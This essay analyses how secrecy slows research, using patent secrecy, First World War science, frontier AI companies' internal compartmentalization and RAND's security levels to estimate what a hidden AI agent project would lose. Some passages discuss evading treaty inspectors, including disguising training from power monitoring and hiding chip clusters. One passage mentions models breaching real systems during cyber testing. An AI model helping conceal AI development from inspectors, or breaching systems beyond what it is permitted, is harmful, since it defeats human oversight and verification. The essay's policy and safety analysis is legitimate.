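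While a secrecy order lasted, an older patent that the secret invention built on received about 1.35 fewer citations than comparable patents. De Rassenfosse and colleagues report this as a 41 percent drop, measured against the average of 3.31 citations across both groups. The comparable patents alone must have averaged about 3.7, which would make the drop closer to 37 percent. A statistical model better suited to citation counts gives 29 percent. The older patents did not regain the missing citations in the five years after an order ended.

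Two checks support the result. Orders that lasted less than a year had no detectable effect, as expected, because those inventions would have stayed unpublished that long anyway. The economists also counted later patents with text similar to each invention's, whether or not they cited the invention, and again found fewer for the secret ones.

Citations from defense contractors fell by about 27 percent of their average, and citations from everyone else fell by about 72 percent. As in the wartime study, organizations with no connection to the government lost the most. This pattern is evidence against another possible explanation for the drop, that inventors kept working in the same fields but stopped patenting or received secrecy orders of their own. That should have affected contractors most, since they knew the system.

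These results don't prove that people learn much from reading patents. In one survey of about 400 American patent holders, only 5 percent named the patent literature as a significant influence on their invention. A secrecy order also stops an inventor from publishing a paper, speaking at a conference or showing the device to customers. Those restrictions may explain more of the missing citations than the unpublished patent document does, and de Rassenfosse and colleagues say they cannot separate the two effects.

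*Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, separately examines citations from the government agencies that had requested the secrecy orders, since their own scientists might have known about the inventions. These citations rose slightly, by less than a tenth of a citation per patent. That fits the idea that secrecy harmed only people who lacked access, but it is weak evidence because the agencies made only about one citation for every eight patents.

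### Earlier publication and duplicated work

A later change in the law made patent applications public sooner. Before November 2000, an American application could stay secret until the Patent Office granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. Under the new rule, the office published applications 18 months after filing. *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018) uses this change to study how earlier disclosure affects the spread of knowledge and later patenting. The change affected inventions of all kinds, so the results don't depend on what military reviewers chose to hide.

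De Rassenfosse and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by the same three economists, and another by Lück and colleagues, as evidence that publishing patents reduces duplicated technology. For example, a company could previously spend more than three years developing a battery seal without knowing that a rival had already filed a patent on it. Now it can find out after a year and a half and work on something else.

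Most of that saving goes to rivals, not to the company that made the seal. Similarly, a publication ban at the battery laboratory would mostly make outsiders repeat work. But if two laboratories were both hidden, each would risk repeating the other's work.

### Scientists cut off from foreign research

The First World War cut scientists off from research they had been using. It split the leading scientific countries into two camps, the Allies and the Central Powers led by Germany. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues, and the boycott did not officially end until 1926.

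Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured how much the split slowed the flow of knowledge. Harvard librarians stamped each journal issue when it arrived, and the stamps show that a leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach them before the war, about 500 days in 1917, and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. International meetings nearly stopped as well, falling from 443 large congresses between 1900 and 1914 to seven between 1915 and 1918.

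The share of references in scientific papers that went to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85 percent compared with the share that went to research from home. Most scientists probably didn't know about the newer work. If they had been refusing to cite their enemies, references to the enemy's prewar research should have fallen in the same way, but they did not.

Good scientists cite the best research, so their citations alone can't show whether access to it made them good. Iaria and colleagues, writing on VoxEU, a website where economists explain their research, give the example of quantum physicists in the 1920s and 1930s, who were very productive and mostly cited one another. The war makes the effect of access easier to measure because it cut scientists off suddenly, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work.

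The war also disrupted science in other ways, so a drop in output after 1914 would not prove much by itself. The economists therefore compared scientists in the same country who had depended on different sources. American biochemists had relied heavily on leading research from enemy countries, while American biologists had relied more on leading research from home. Both groups experienced the same war, but the biochemists lost access to much more of the research they used to read.

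After 1914, the biochemists' output of papers in top journals fell by about 30 percent compared with the biologists'. Across all the countries and fields in the study, scientists who had depended on enemy research produced less work that earned a Nobel Prize nomination. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms, and fewer that later appeared in patents.

The loss was at least twice as large for scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1 percent of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3 percent. Scientists with above-median output lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as those below the median, though they also had more papers to lose. If a government recruits brilliant people for a secret program and then keeps important results from them, it may therefore waste much of their talent.

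The results held when the economists left out chemists, who developed poison gas and might have done more war work than scientists in other fields. The economists also checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who had relied on foreign research did not die at a higher rate. The results also held when they counted only papers in journals from a scientist's own camp, so rejections by foreign editors don't fully explain the decline.

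### Whose progress these studies measure

The losses in the patent studies fell mostly on outsiders. De Rassenfosse and colleagues leave out citations that owners make to their own patents, so they don't measure how secrecy affected the owners' research. Gross examined those citations separately and found that long secrecy had no detectable effect on them. That suggests inventors could keep building on their own secret work, although such citations were rare and a small effect would be easy to miss. A 41 percent drop in citations from other people therefore doesn't mean that concealment sets back a secret program's own research by 41 percent.

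The firms that left their fields after the war suffered from their own secrecy, but the damage seems to have been mainly commercial. A government that funds a hidden weapon doesn't need to sell or patent it. Its researchers are more like the wartime contractors, who had a paying customer and showed no clear change.

The secret-holder can also bear some of the outsiders' loss. If the hidden battery laboratory had published its new cell, rival companies might have improved it, and the laboratory could have used the ideas in their patents. Instead, it has to make those improvements itself. The missing citations suggest that this loss could be substantial, although a citation count can't show how many of the missing inventions would have helped the laboratory.

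The study of wartime science is closer to what compartmentalization does to the people inside a program. When officials barred Szilard from learning about the centrifuge, he was in much the same position as the American biochemists. But the 30 percent figure does not apply directly to a divided program, because the biochemists lost recent work from an entire foreign scientific community, while a physicist at Chicago lost the results of a few colleagues. That loss might have mattered less to him, or he might have needed exactly those results.

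It transfers even less well to a hidden team that shares everything internally and can still read everything published, as a covert AI project probably could. No group in these studies was in that position. The biochemists lost both the journals and the chance to meet the people who wrote for them, whereas a hidden team would keep the journals and lose most of the conversations. We cannot tell from the wartime data how much of the 30 percent came from each loss.

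## Secrecy inside frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies come closer to that position than the biochemists did. They keep many methods secret but can still read whatever others publish. They also hire staff and buy equipment under their own names, so they avoid most of the burdens of a covert program. Some have recently limited what their own researchers can learn about each other's work, which makes these companies the closest current example of compartmentalized AI research.

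### Walls at Anthropic and OpenAI

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023 that over the previous few months the company had begun telling people about a "compute multiplier" only if they needed to know. Amodei used the term for changes to the design of Anthropic's models that made training more efficient, because each one was equivalent to having more compute. Anthropic had about 150 employees at the time. A very small number of them could still leak all of the multipliers, and a larger number could leak one.

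Amodei compared this to how intelligence agencies and resistance cells operate, and encouraged other companies to copy it. He thought a company of 1,000 people who all knew every secret was guaranteed to have a leaker and a spy. Some secrets were as short as a one-line equation, which an employee could memorize.

He didn't say the policy slowed work when he described it, but it could. Two multipliers may work badly together, or one may make another unnecessary. An engineer who knows only her own multiplier can't check for these problems, so the few people who know them all have to notice. That may be a small burden with 150 employees, since those few people can probably keep up with everyone's work, but it would be harder in a company of several thousand.

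The Financial Times made OpenAI's system public in July 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), the newspaper's unnamed sources described stricter controls on sensitive information and closer vetting of staff. OpenAI had sped up these changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model that January. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Limiting what OpenAI's researchers can share with each other would not prevent distillation, because a rival can collect the answers as a customer.

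OpenAI called its approach "information tenting". According to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*, only people whom OpenAI had formally "read in" to a project could see or discuss it, which kept even senior staff out of one another's work. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, adds that OpenAI limited where staff could talk about sensitive work and blocked its computers from the internet unless someone approved a connection. He also writes that Meta was then trying to hire OpenAI's researchers, reportedly with signing bonuses as high as nine figures. Researchers who have seen only one project can take less information with them when they leave.

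City AM also reports that tenting "frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration". This is the most direct evidence that compartmentalization has slowed a frontier AI company, but it is weak because City AM gives no example, names nobody affected and doesn't estimate the delay. Slower collaboration also might not delay a project much if people have other work to do while they wait for permission. Staff at HP Labs made a similar complaint about delay, which makes this one believable but doesn't help measure the delay.

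It is also unclear how strict the tents were. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, five people familiar with the company's practices said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. Both reports could be accurate if OpenAI put a few sensitive projects in tents and left the rest of its code open, or if some of the five were describing earlier years. But if most engineers could read most of the code, OpenAI's rapid progress is weak evidence of how research fares under strict compartmentalization.

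According to one of the people who spoke to The Indian Express, a senior OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to its security infrastructure in August 2026. That is a lot of labor, but much of it may have gone into keeping out hackers. Because the reassigned staff were production engineers, products may also have suffered more than research.

In October 2026 federal agents arrested a former OpenAI engineer on charges of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an AI tool meant for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The allegations are unproven. If they are true, the case shows that an internal search tool with access to everything also helps a spy who has a staff login.

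Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so tense. His remark is good evidence that people inside these companies expect strict security to slow them down. It also suggests that companies adopt the least disruptive protections first and put off those they expect to disrupt work more. In that case, the slowdown from today's restrictions, even if someone measured it, would understate the slowdown from stricter ones.

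### Publication limits at Apple and DeepMind

Apple had a more extreme form of secrecy a decade earlier. In October 2015 the Bloomberg reporter Jack Clark wrote that Apple's reluctance to publish its AI research was limiting its effectiveness and its hiring, according to The Mac Observer's summary, *Bloomberg Suggests Apple's Secrecy Hurting AI Software Development*. Apple had published no AI papers, did not let its AI staff announce that they worked there, and sent people to conferences only to listen.

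Apple also kept secrets between its own teams. According to AppleInsider's *Apple's secrecy hampering AI development, report says*, the company told its AI staff to lock their offices whenever they left and didn't tell them what similar teams were doing. 9to5Mac's *Apple’s artificial intelligence work is being hurt by its extreme secrecy* (2015) cites Apple Maps as an example of the harm, since its developers supposedly suffered from being out of touch with outside research and with other teams at Apple. Because both kinds of secrecy were present, we can't tell from this example which one did the damage.

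The evidence about recruitment is clearer. *Apple's Secrecy Hurts Its AI Software Development* (pbokelly, 2015), a blog post, quotes a passage from Clark's article that discusses Trevor Darrell, who ran a machine-learning research center at the University of California, Berkeley. Darrell said that top students cared most about being able to keep publishing and stay visible in their field. Sergey Levine, a researcher at Google and Berkeley, said of Apple's conditions, "It's very hard to do science like that." Academics have an interest in defending publication, and Levine worked for a competitor, but Darrell was well placed to know what his students wanted.

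Apple's decision to let its AI researchers publish is better evidence that secrecy was hurting the company than its critics' opinions are. Apple announced the change at a major AI conference in December 2016, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Apple's AI team publishes its first research paper* (2016) reports that the first paper appeared the same month. Fortune (2016) describes the change as a response to criticism and says the ban on publishing had hurt Apple's ability to attract top talent. Apple valued secrecy so much that it would hardly have given some of it up unless it thought the ban was doing harm. Still, Apple was hiring dozens of AI specialists even under the ban, and nobody seems to have estimated how much faster it worked afterwards. The announcement was about papers, so Apple may have kept its limits on what teams could share with each other.

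A student who disliked Apple's rules in 2015 could go to Google, which published regularly and had just announced a residency program for AI research. By 2025 Google was more guarded too. That April, the Financial Times reported new limits on publishing at Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory. An Investing.com summary, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), lists a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. The embargo covers "strategic" papers on generative AI, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). A current researcher told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most large language models, in 2017.

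DeepMind's researchers also complained about the company holding back work that showed Google's models performing poorly and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the head of a European AI startup predicts that the rules will stifle innovation.

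That prediction is mostly about outsiders, and as with the secret patents, their loss is a poor guide to what DeepMind itself loses. None of these accounts suggests that DeepMind stopped its own staff from reading a paper that was waiting for release. DeepMind probably loses less than outsiders do. Its researchers spend time seeking approvals, outside critics see their mistakes six months later, and some may leave. If most leading companies have similar rules, fewer researchers will leave, because they would gain less by moving. Apple had trouble hiring partly because its competitors were open.

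### Outside reviewers and safety pauses

By the second half of 2026, the main arguments over access were about people outside the companies. OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. The firings could lead other employees to stop talking to outside researchers even about things they are allowed to share, though this would be hard to observe.

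Anthropic agreed to give staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, "employee-like access" to its offices and internal tools. It told employees to share information with them, except in a few categories, such as model architectures, that it thought likely to leak. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes other safeguards that companies discussed in October 2026. Employees might watch the visiting evaluators work, and an evaluator based at one company might not be able to work at another at the same time. These rules can make a safety review worse, because the design details a company wants to hide may be the ones a reviewer needs to judge the risk. They are unlikely to slow the company's own researchers much, since those researchers already have the information.

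Companies also stopped or delayed work in 2026 for reasons unrelated to secrecy. On 18 November OpenAI acknowledged that it had temporarily stopped training some systems and delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model to meet its own safety standards, according to Inc. Russia, which relays reporting by Axios. Anthropic suspended outside testing of its models' hacking abilities after three of them got into real computer systems during evaluations. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* gives an account of the new controls dated 31 August. These delays don't count toward the concealment penalty, because a company with no secrets would have faced them too if it had the same models and standards.

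AI companies also limit which customers can use a new model. The Information reports that OpenAI first released GPT 5.6 to a small group of partners at the federal government's request, with officials approving each customer. Anthropic had released its Mythos model to selected partners in April. A company's own researchers can use a model every day for months before the public gets it, so a late release doesn't mean that research was slow.

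### Why fast progress does not show that secrecy is free

AI companies improved their models very quickly while becoming more secretive. That progress doesn't show that secrecy was harmless to their research, because they were also getting far more of everything else that research needs. In the 2023 podcast, Amodei accepted $100 million as the rough order of magnitude for training a leading model. By August 2025 the cost was approaching $1 billion, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary. AI systems were also doing more of the work. According to the commentary, AI already wrote over a quarter of Google's new code, and Google's engineers had a coding assistant trained on the company's private data.

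Growth rates in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), help show how large a loss could go unnoticed. Better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which is like having three times as much compute each year. Companies have also increased the compute they use to train their leading models about fivefold a year. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about fifteenfold a year.

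Suppose compartmentalization slowed research so much that better algorithms brought only a twofold gain each year instead of a threefold one. Algorithmic progress that used to take 12 months would then take 19. But with five times as much compute every year, the company's total gain would still be tenfold a year, and it would reach a fifteenfold gain in about 14 months instead of 12. Outsiders would see rapid progress and have no way to tell that the company's researchers were finding new techniques much more slowly than they could have.

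These numbers are only an illustration. The estimate for algorithms comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, mostly before Anthropic and OpenAI restricted the flow of information internally, so it doesn't measure the effect of those restrictions. Companies also published a great deal in that period. For example, Amodei and other researchers published the idea behind reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of improving a model with people's judgments of its answers. The RAND report describes how much a thief would have gained from an early look at this method. Secretive companies still benefit from methods like it, and from the transformer. If publication limits slow the supply of such ideas, the companies may not feel the loss until years later.

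Google's recent history shows that a company's position in the AI race is weak evidence about the effects of secrecy. Fortune (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 outperformed all rival models in late 2025, more than six months after the news of DeepMind's publication limits. By August 2026 Google's models had fallen behind the leading American ones, and Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed release dates in June and mid-July. Fortune connects DeepMind's troubles with stalled models and staff burnout. Google's lead in 2025 doesn't show that the publication limits helped it, nor does its decline in 2026 show that they hurt it.

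### RAND's five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the most detailed account of what stricter secrecy would involve for an AI company. An earlier RAND report dealt with protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers without restricting what its staff discuss. Algorithmic insights are harder to protect because they are in documents, code and people's heads, and some of the most valuable are short enough to leak in a conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartmentalization their central principle.

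RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* sets out five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last. Level 1 should stop an amateur who spends a few days and up to $1,000 on an attack. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. Level 5 is meant to defend against the most important operations of the most capable governments, which might assign 1,000 people and $1 billion to a single target over several years. According to the report, even a company at level 5 could plausibly claim only to stop most of these operations.

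They illustrate the levels with an imaginary company in which one team has found a recipe for training models with much less compute than rivals need. Dr. Chen, who works on another team that chooses training data, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data, to help her team decide what to collect next.

In a company with no security rules, Dr. Chen asks a colleague, who pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 1, the company encrypts and logs its messages, but she and every other employee can still open the recipe. At level 2, she has to ask her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary. This informal need-to-know rule works only as well as the managers' judgment.

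Formal compartments begin at level 3. The training team's work gets the codeword ALPINE and Dr. Chen's gets SUMMIT, and employees sign a separate secrecy agreement for each compartment they enter. When someone from ALPINE writes Dr. Chen a summary that leaves out the techniques, the company's monitoring software raises an alert because nothing has passed between the two compartments before.

At level 4, two people in ALPINE must approve the summary. The recipient's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if it leaked, and her computer tracks every document she derives from it. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so a hacker who took over all of SUMMIT's servers would learn nothing about ALPINE beyond what the summary contains. Staff face strict rules on international travel, must report certain personal relationships, and can work remotely only from fixed, company-approved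 locations. They are not allowed to use AI coding assistants that run outside the company's systems. A leading AI company could use its own models instead, but a smaller one might lose a lot of coding help.

By level 5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. The two teams are in separate shielded buildings, and nobody can belong to both. Her question goes through administrators who are not allowed to see the technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary and a security officer reviews it. Staff then carry it on a removable drive to a handover point, and two people must be present. Nobody may work on algorithmic insights from home. The company restricts travel and might require staff to live on or next to the site. It may also limit access to people with a security clearance from one country, which would exclude many researchers at a company that hires worldwide.

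Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 1 and 2 to impose minimal burden. They think the constraints become noticeable at level 3, and that levels 4 and 5 are "a fundamentally different mode of operation". Anthropic's 2023 policy sounds roughly like level 2, and OpenAI's practice of reading people in to projects sounds like part of level 3. The reports about these companies are therefore evidence about the mild end of the scale.

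### Why level 5 is hard for AI research

At level 5, staff in the most sensitive compartments can't belong to more than one. The RAND researchers single out this rule as particularly challenging because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. They say little more about this, but Dr. Chen's question is a good example. The best recipe depends on the data and the best data depends on the recipe, so someone who knows both can improve them together, while two people who each know only one have to take turns.

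The scenarios focus on what a thief could steal at each level and include no estimate of how long Dr. Chen waits for answers. Suppose she has six questions, each prompted by the answer to the one before. If each exchange takes a week at level 5, she finishes in six weeks, while at level 1 she might have finished in an afternoon. She can do other work in the meantime, but her team may have to choose its data before the last answer arrives.

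A clean summary could also leave out the most useful fact. Dr. Chen might learn from it, for instance, that the recipe works best on long documents, but not that this is only because of a setting ALPINE could easily change. She would then collect long documents, and nobody would suggest changing the setting. The Chicago physicists had the same problem when du Pont asked them how far apart to put the Hanford reactors.

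This gets worse as a company creates more compartments. Three compartments form three pairs that might need to exchange something, while six form fifteen. RAND leaves the number and boundaries to each company, but its argument for compartments favors having many, because a spy then needs a separate operation for each one. A company could instead put all its main researchers in one large compartment and still follow the rules on buildings, travel and housing. It would then be much like Los Alamos, and just as vulnerable to a spy like Klaus Fuchs.

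The level 5 rules therefore probably differ a great deal in how much they slow research. The ban on belonging to two compartments stops a data specialist from talking to someone who designs training methods. Having to live on site might make a job unattractive, and a ban on foreign staff would shrink the pool of recruits, but neither rule stops such conversations among the people who do join.

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next one or two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. Anthropic doesn't say whether the obstacle is lost speed, cost or engineering, so this supports the view that such measures are difficult but doesn't show that they slow research.

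Anthropic also aims, by January 2027, to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for signs of theft or sabotage, by people or by AI systems. With this kind of monitoring, a company can let researchers read other teams' work as long as it can see who has read it. That should lead to fewer lost ideas than restricting access would, although it catches some thieves only after they have read the secret. Anthropic still shares a good deal internally, and gives all full-time employees the unredacted version of the roadmap.

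### What the RAND evidence can support

The RAND report draws on published literature, a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and interviews with eight experts that lasted about 45 minutes each. Twenty experts took part in the workshop, ten in person and ten by completing worksheets in their own time. The report lists four participants under security engineering, four under security leadership, three under human intelligence (spying by people), and only one each under AI research and AI safety.

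This group was well suited to describing how a spy might steal an algorithm but less suited to judging how much compartmentalization would slow an AI researcher, though some of the security specialists have probably seen how researchers react to new rules. The RAND researchers later sought comments from people attending the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but asked about missing attacks, misplaced measures and unclear definitions rather than the effect on research speed.

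The report doesn't measure how much any security level slows work, even in its numerical ratings. Participants rated how feasible each attack was for each kind of opponent and how well security measures would stop it. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find levels that were too weak or too strong, then adjusted the levels to balance protection against cost. The sequence of levels did not come from a trial in a working AI company.

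The report does record a disagreement among participants about whether the strictest measures were worth the burden on productivity, collaboration and company culture. Those who stressed the burden did not generally dispute the need for strong security. Supporters of strong security did not generally deny that the burden was heavy, which carries some weight because they had a reason to play it down. But that burden could include the expense of a shielded building or staff's dislike of the travel rules, and the report doesn't separate these from lost research time.

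Anthropic may be able to produce better evidence. One of its long-term security projects is a mock secure research environment, and it set a target of 30 September 2026 for the first phase of this work. If it timed researchers on the same tasks inside and outside such an environment, it could measure at least the delays they notice. Finding out whether they also had fewer good ideas inside it would take a much longer trial.

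## How much a hidden AI agent project would lose

Without a trial of that kind, any estimate of how much an AI project would lose by hiding has to rely on indirect evidence. Suppose a government signs an agreement restricting autonomous AI agents, then sets up a secret team to develop them anyway. The team would probably have fewer chips and researchers than a leading AI company, and it would also get less out of the ones it had. The concealment penalty includes only the second loss, because it compares the team with an open one that has the same people, money and equipment. But a project that has to stay small to avoid detection suffers both losses.

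### Experts, large tests and customers

Few people know how to improve a leading AI model. If Scher is right that governments could monitor most of them, a hidden project would have to rely on less experienced recruits, who would lack the tacit knowledge that weapons programs struggled to pass on.

A small staff slows a project less than its size suggests, though. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents an economic model of automated AI research in which people working in parallel partly repeat each other's work, so doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress. By the same logic, a team of half the size loses less than half its speed.

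Ideas that need large tests are a bigger problem. Scher cites AI developers who say that many techniques work in small experiments but fail in large models, so a team has to test them at scale to know which to keep.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that scale also changes how much a good technique helps. They trained small language models, replaced modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute the models then needed to perform as well. Together, the components they tested improved efficiency less than tenfold, while an earlier estimate put the total gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

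Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. At the scale of 2023 models, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. About 1,300-fold of it came from the transformer and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data, both of which help more at larger scales. A team with few chips would therefore benefit much less from the same published techniques than a large company. The largest model in the study had only 29 million weights, however, so the figures for big models are extrapolations.

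The number of chips a team could hide is uncertain. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, concludes that nobody could completely rule out a hidden data center equivalent to 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although the larger one would be difficult to conceal. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that many companies have used to train AI. As a rough upper limit, outsiders might be unable to account for about a million of the 20.2 million chips produced so far.

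Disguising the work can also waste some of the chips' capacity, which counts toward the concealment penalty. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether an inspector with a power meter could tell that a data center was training a model when its owner claimed to be only running finished ones. Most of the disguises failed. The few that made detection harder reduced either how much computing the site could do or how efficiently the model learned. This evidence applies only to sites that inspectors already know about.

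A hidden team would also have no customers to show it where its agents fail or to help pay for chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a feedback loop in which better models bring in money for compute and data, which lead to better models. A government could replace the money, but it would struggle to reproduce the range of tasks that customers bring. The loss would be smallest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check an agent's answer without users. It would probably be larger for an agent meant to negotiate contracts.

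Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, considers the same problem in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He concedes that a company could hardly hide training that depended on millions of customer interactions, but he expects that if companies achieve AGI in the next few years, they will be able to keep it secret.

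### Fewer people checking the agents

Kokotajlo worries more about safety than about speed. He guesses that a leading company typically has a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it, and he expects companies to try to keep AGI secret for longer. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the newest systems were trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere and did calculations before concluding it was safe. He expects equally serious arguments inside a secret AI project, but "with fewer calculations and more speculation".

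He once thought openness would be harmful because it would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that openness would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the systems. He would tell the public what the latest systems can do and let outside scientists study them, while keeping the models' weights away from terrorists. His estimate of 10 to 1,000 times is a guess, and an outsider who can only query a model may contribute less than an insider who can see how the company trained it.

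AI systems could do some of the checking. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that researchers who no longer write code have more time to review it. AI systems also leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them more constantly than people would accept. But automated researchers produce far more code and experiments to review, and the remaining humans may no longer know the system well enough to spot mistakes. If very few researchers remain, a handful of people could decide with little restraint whether to develop dangerous capabilities.

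A small safety team doesn't necessarily slow a project down, and may even speed it up, because the project has fewer reasons to pause if the team finds fewer problems. But an agent with an unnoticed fault could later harm the project or the public. That risk is a good argument against developing agents in secret, but it doesn't give inspectors any extra time to find the project.

### Reasons the penalty could be small

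The hidden team could still read everything other researchers publish. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with little compute fare against the leaders. In its model, those with little compute keep gaining in the long run as long as the field shares some of its progress, though companies can slow them by keeping techniques secret.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, 2026) attributes 14 to 18 percent of the differences in performance between language models to the company that made them, after allowing for compute and shared progress, which gives some idea of how much companies keep to themselves. Among smaller models, some developers used compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others. A hidden team that relied on published work could therefore start well behind, but so could an open newcomer. An agreement that restricted research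 everywhere would also leave both with fewer new papers to read.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the best evidence that a small team could invent its own techniques. It lists 36 innovations used in two openly released models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute the original experiments used. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips. Scher cites this finding and calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable". Nine innovations needed almost no training runs because they were mostly faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of those nine still needed many chips for a short test.

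Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation, so his figures exclude most failed attempts, earlier research and later tests at larger scales. He also had to leave out the private techniques of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The hardware used for an innovation has roughly doubled each year, and on that trend the median would be about 1,000 H100s by 2028. That is still only a tenth the size of the smaller hidden site that *How to Catch a GPU* says nobody can rule out. Researchers who were short of chips might also learn to use them more carefully.

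The transformer helps reconcile Barnett's findings with those of Gundlach and colleagues. Its inventors ran their experiments on one machine with eight chips much weaker than H100s, yet its advantage grew as models got larger. A small hidden team could have invented it, but would have struggled to find out how good it was, and even more to benefit fully from it.

People sometimes cite DeepSeek-V3 as another reason to think that a small project could succeed. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that it took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while a comparable Llama model took 30.8 million on better chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, and it doesn't include the experiments before the training run. DeepSeek's chief executive said that the problem had never been money, but bans on shipments of advanced chips. The company also worked openly, so its success is evidence about the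 effects of a chip shortage rather than the effects of secrecy.

Good records also reduce the penalty, as they do in any software project with more than one site. But Scher points out that researchers' notes and files leave a paper trail for investigators. A team that wrote little down would be harder to investigate but would forget more and repeat more of its own work.

### Compute or labor?

The harm from a chip shortage would depend on whether researchers can make up for it. Good researchers might need fewer experiments because they choose and design them better. But if an idea has to work in a large model, somebody eventually has to test it in one, and more researchers can't replace the chips needed for that test.

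Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, more of one input can largely make up for less of the other, and when it is 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycles and riders. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between 2014 and 2024.

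Whitfill and Wu got two opposite answers. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. That gave an estimate of 2.58, which means researchers can replace compute fairly easily. They then measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the leading models. Those models had grown so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

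The difference would matter enormously to a hidden team. Suppose it has as many researchers as an open team but a tenth of the compute, and both inputs carry equal weight in the standard formula:

research effort = (½ × compute^r + ½ × labor^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

With σ at 2.58, the hidden team would have about 46 percent of the open team's research effort, and it could close the gap by employing two and a half times as many people. With σ close to 0, it would have 10 percent, and no amount of hiring would help. The equal weights are a simplifying assumption.

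Both estimates are uncertain because they come from 27 yearly observations of four companies, with headcounts that don't separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. An estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that OpenAI used 90 percent of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would change σ if the true ratio shifted over the years, but not if it stayed constant. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

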